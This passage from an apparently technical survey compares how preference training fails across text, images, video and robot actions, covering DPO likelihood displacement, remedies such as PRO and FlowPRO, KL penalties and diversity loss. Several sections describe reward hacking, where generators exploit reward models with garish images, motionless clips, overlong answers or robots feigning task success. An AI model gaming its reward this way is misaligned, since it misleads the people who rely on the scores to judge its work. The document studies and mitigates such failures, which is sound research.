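The winner's lead over the loser grows by 0.25, as intended, but the word with the opposite meaning gains the most. Diffusion-DPO can fail in the same way when it pushes a velocity prediction away from the loser's value and past the winner's.

The similarity extends to the mathematics. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the model's internal representations over the winner and the loser. Razin and colleagues predict which pairs will do the most damage from

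H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A high value means the winner is likely to lose probability. Fu and colleagues' condition for images has the same form, with the gradients of the denoising errors in place of H_w and H_l. In both cases, the loser resembles the winner so closely that pushing the model away from the loser outweighs pulling it towards the winner.

This is the best evidence that a failure has the same cause in different domains. It also shows that the likelihood substitutes aren't solely responsible, since language models fail in this way with exact likelihoods. But the substitutes still affect the outcome. In the VideoAlign experiments, how well the videos matched their prompts depended heavily on how β varied with the noise level, a choice that DPO for text doesn't involve.

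Whether a drop in the preferred output's probability is a problem depends on which outputs become more likely instead. In one test, Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability of "yes" in lower case and with a leading space rose. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that win rates improved at first while the preferred summaries became less likely.

### Which remedies transfer?

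Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the falling likelihoods to a missing part of the DPO loss. They show that, with unlimited data, DPO has the same gradient as

−β · average of s(x) · log p_θ(x) + average of ½ · B( r(x_1) − r(x_2) )

Here s(x) is how often output x wins, minus one half, and r is the implicit reward. B(D) equals −½ · [ log sigmoid(D) + log sigmoid(−D) ] − log 2, which is zero when D is zero and grows as D moves away from zero in either direction. The first term raises good outputs and lowers bad ones. The second keeps the implicit rewards of all possible outputs close together. Ordinary DPO computes the second term only for the labelled pairs, so it does not penalize a drop in the implicit rewards of both members of a pair relative to all other outputs.

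Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) restores the comparison with unlabelled answers by treating them all as a single answer. The probability of that answer is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers, so calculating it takes almost no computation. When Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter language model with DPO, its answers became much longer and its win rate fell, while with PRO both stayed steady. The gap was smaller on a second model after they tuned each method. On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 18.4%, and two versions of PRO scored 20.2% and 20.5%.

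A diffusion model cannot easily compute these probabilities, but a simpler version of the remedy works without them. Any single long answer is so improbable that doubling its probability barely changes the total probability of all the others. The implicit reward of the combined answer therefore stays close to zero, and B reduces to a penalty on each labelled output's implicit reward. FlowPRO applies this penalty, apart from a constant, to robot actions, using denoising losses to estimate the rewards. ThermoDPO uses a different term to protect the winner in images.

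Updating the reward model during training also helps in several domains, though methods differ in the information they use to update it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses the language model's internal states, and CoRe retrains a video reward model on the generator's latest clips. For images, *The Image as Its Own Reward* trains the reward model adversarially. It reports that, with PickScore as the reward, people preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons.

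Advice on choosing preference pairs for text conflicts with practice in video and robotics. For text, Razin and colleagues removed the pairs whose winner and loser had the most similar internal representations, which preserved refusals better than adding an imitation loss. DenseDPO makes the two video clips in a pair more similar so that raters do not reward slow motion, and FlowPRO starts both robot movements from the same state. These methods need similar pairs to show which detail people prefer, but training on such pairs is also most likely to reduce the winner's probability. A developer who applied the text advice to video could remove the most informative comparisons. FlowPRO keeps similar pairs and relies on its extra loss terms to protect the winner.

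The evidence on KL penalties seems to conflict too. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, the penalty preserved image quality at the same GenEval score.

Both results can be true because the comparisons differ. Gao and colleagues compared models at the same KL divergence, where the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. At the same proxy score, a model trained with the penalty would have diverged less from the original model, which helps once over-optimization has begun. The higher proxy score also brought no benefit in their experiments, whereas a higher GenEval score usually means that the picture contains the right objects.

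Limiting distance from the reference model may not be the best way to prevent over-optimization in any domain. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) steers a language model away from answers that its training data does not support, and avoids over-optimization even at larger KL divergences from the reference model. GARDO similarly penalizes only images with suspicious rewards.

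Remedies for diversity loss need more adaptation. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, the language-model method FlowRL preserves different solutions to mathematical problems by training the model towards a distribution of good answers instead of the highest score. The same aim applies to robots, but someone has to decide what counts as a different solution for each kind of output. Two proofs can differ in their reasoning, two portraits in style, and two robot movements in which side of an obstacle they pass.

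### Are continuous outputs easier to exploit?

Su and colleagues, who developed CoRe, argue that rewards on video latents are especially easy to exploit. Latents are continuous, so a small change in one number can raise the reward, whereas text changes one token at a time. The reward model also reads the latent directly, without a decoder, and its gradient reaches the generator through a single denoising step. When they optimized a fixed reward without training on real videos, the clips began to blur around step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. When they added real videos to the training, the decline took several hundred steps.

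Only the first of these reasons is about the output itself. A developer can decode a video before scoring it, or use a policy gradient instead of the reward's gradient. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* also scored latents, and its image model improved for a while before over-optimization set in. The collapse in the CoRe experiments was therefore fast partly because of how Su and colleagues connected the reward to the generator.

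Han and colleagues' drift argument is that a small push in the wrong direction can make an image unrealistic, while a language model always produces valid tokens. But valid tokens can still form nonsense. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good answers from a dataset, and their first attempts to train on the remainder produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. A language model's weights are also continuous, so many small updates can shift probability towards such text.

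In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Janus-Pro exploited common image rewards while generating discrete tokens. Exploiting these rewards therefore doesn't require continuous outputs, although they could still make the exploitation faster or worse.

For robots, the argument is that each error affects the next observation. A language model's mistakes also affect its later output, since each token depends on the earlier ones. But a user can discard a bad answer and rerun the same prompt, while a robot often can't undo what it has done.

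### Images, video, actions and text compared

| Output | Usual feedback | Form of over-optimization | Form of diversity loss | Who notices | Remedy with most support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Preference scores; checks of objects or lettering | Garish colours, missing backgrounds, malformed objects | One style or composition | Viewers, if they look beyond the scores | KL penalty, with checks on separate measures |
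| Video | Scores for appearance, motion and match to prompt | Too little movement | Still or similar clips | Viewers; measures of movement | Motion-matched pairs or motion-aware rewards |
| Actions | Task success; human corrections | Apparent success, such as opening the wrong drawer | Fewer routes or grasps | Operators see failed tasks but may miss lost routes | Corrections from the same state, while staying near the reference |
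| Text | Pairwise choices by people or models | Long or apologetic answers | Fewer kinds of solution | Readers may miss or even reward it | Early stopping or a KL limit, with control for length |

Human raters may share the reward's bias. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that users tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models learn this preference, which is why many evaluations now correct for length. More human ratings of the same kind would not remove the bias. In the video-editing study, by contrast, the automatic reward preferred clips with missing frames but raters overwhelmingly rejected them, so ordinary human comparisons revealed the problem.

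The table cannot show which domain has the worst over-optimization, because a fall in a gold model's score, a drop in dynamic degree and a robot opening the wrong drawer have no common unit. The base models also differ in size and age, and a detector that counts objects can be exploited in different ways from a model of human taste. Even the KL divergence usually means different things for text and for diffusion models. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling on the same language model, so using it to compare text with video would be even less reliable.

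Running one method in several domains removes some of these differences. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) does this for images and DNA. Its method searches for high-reward outputs, trains the model on them and repeats. The image experiments fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts, and the DNA experiments use a diffusion model that generates discrete sequences. Both test whether rewards can rise without a loss of diversity or naturalness.

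This tests whether one algorithm can handle both continuous and discrete outputs. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because a reward for DNA does not measure what people like, and the base models and rewards differ between the two tasks. *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a 2024 paper that covers a wider range of outputs, *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*.

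Models that generate video and sound together allow a closer comparison, because both outputs come from the same model and prompt. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) warns that improving one output can hide a decline in the other, and that a model can exploit flaws in a synchronization score. It recommends checking that the score falls when a clip's sound is shifted in time, and running human comparisons that are not used in training. The paper describes stable preference training for such models as an open problem.
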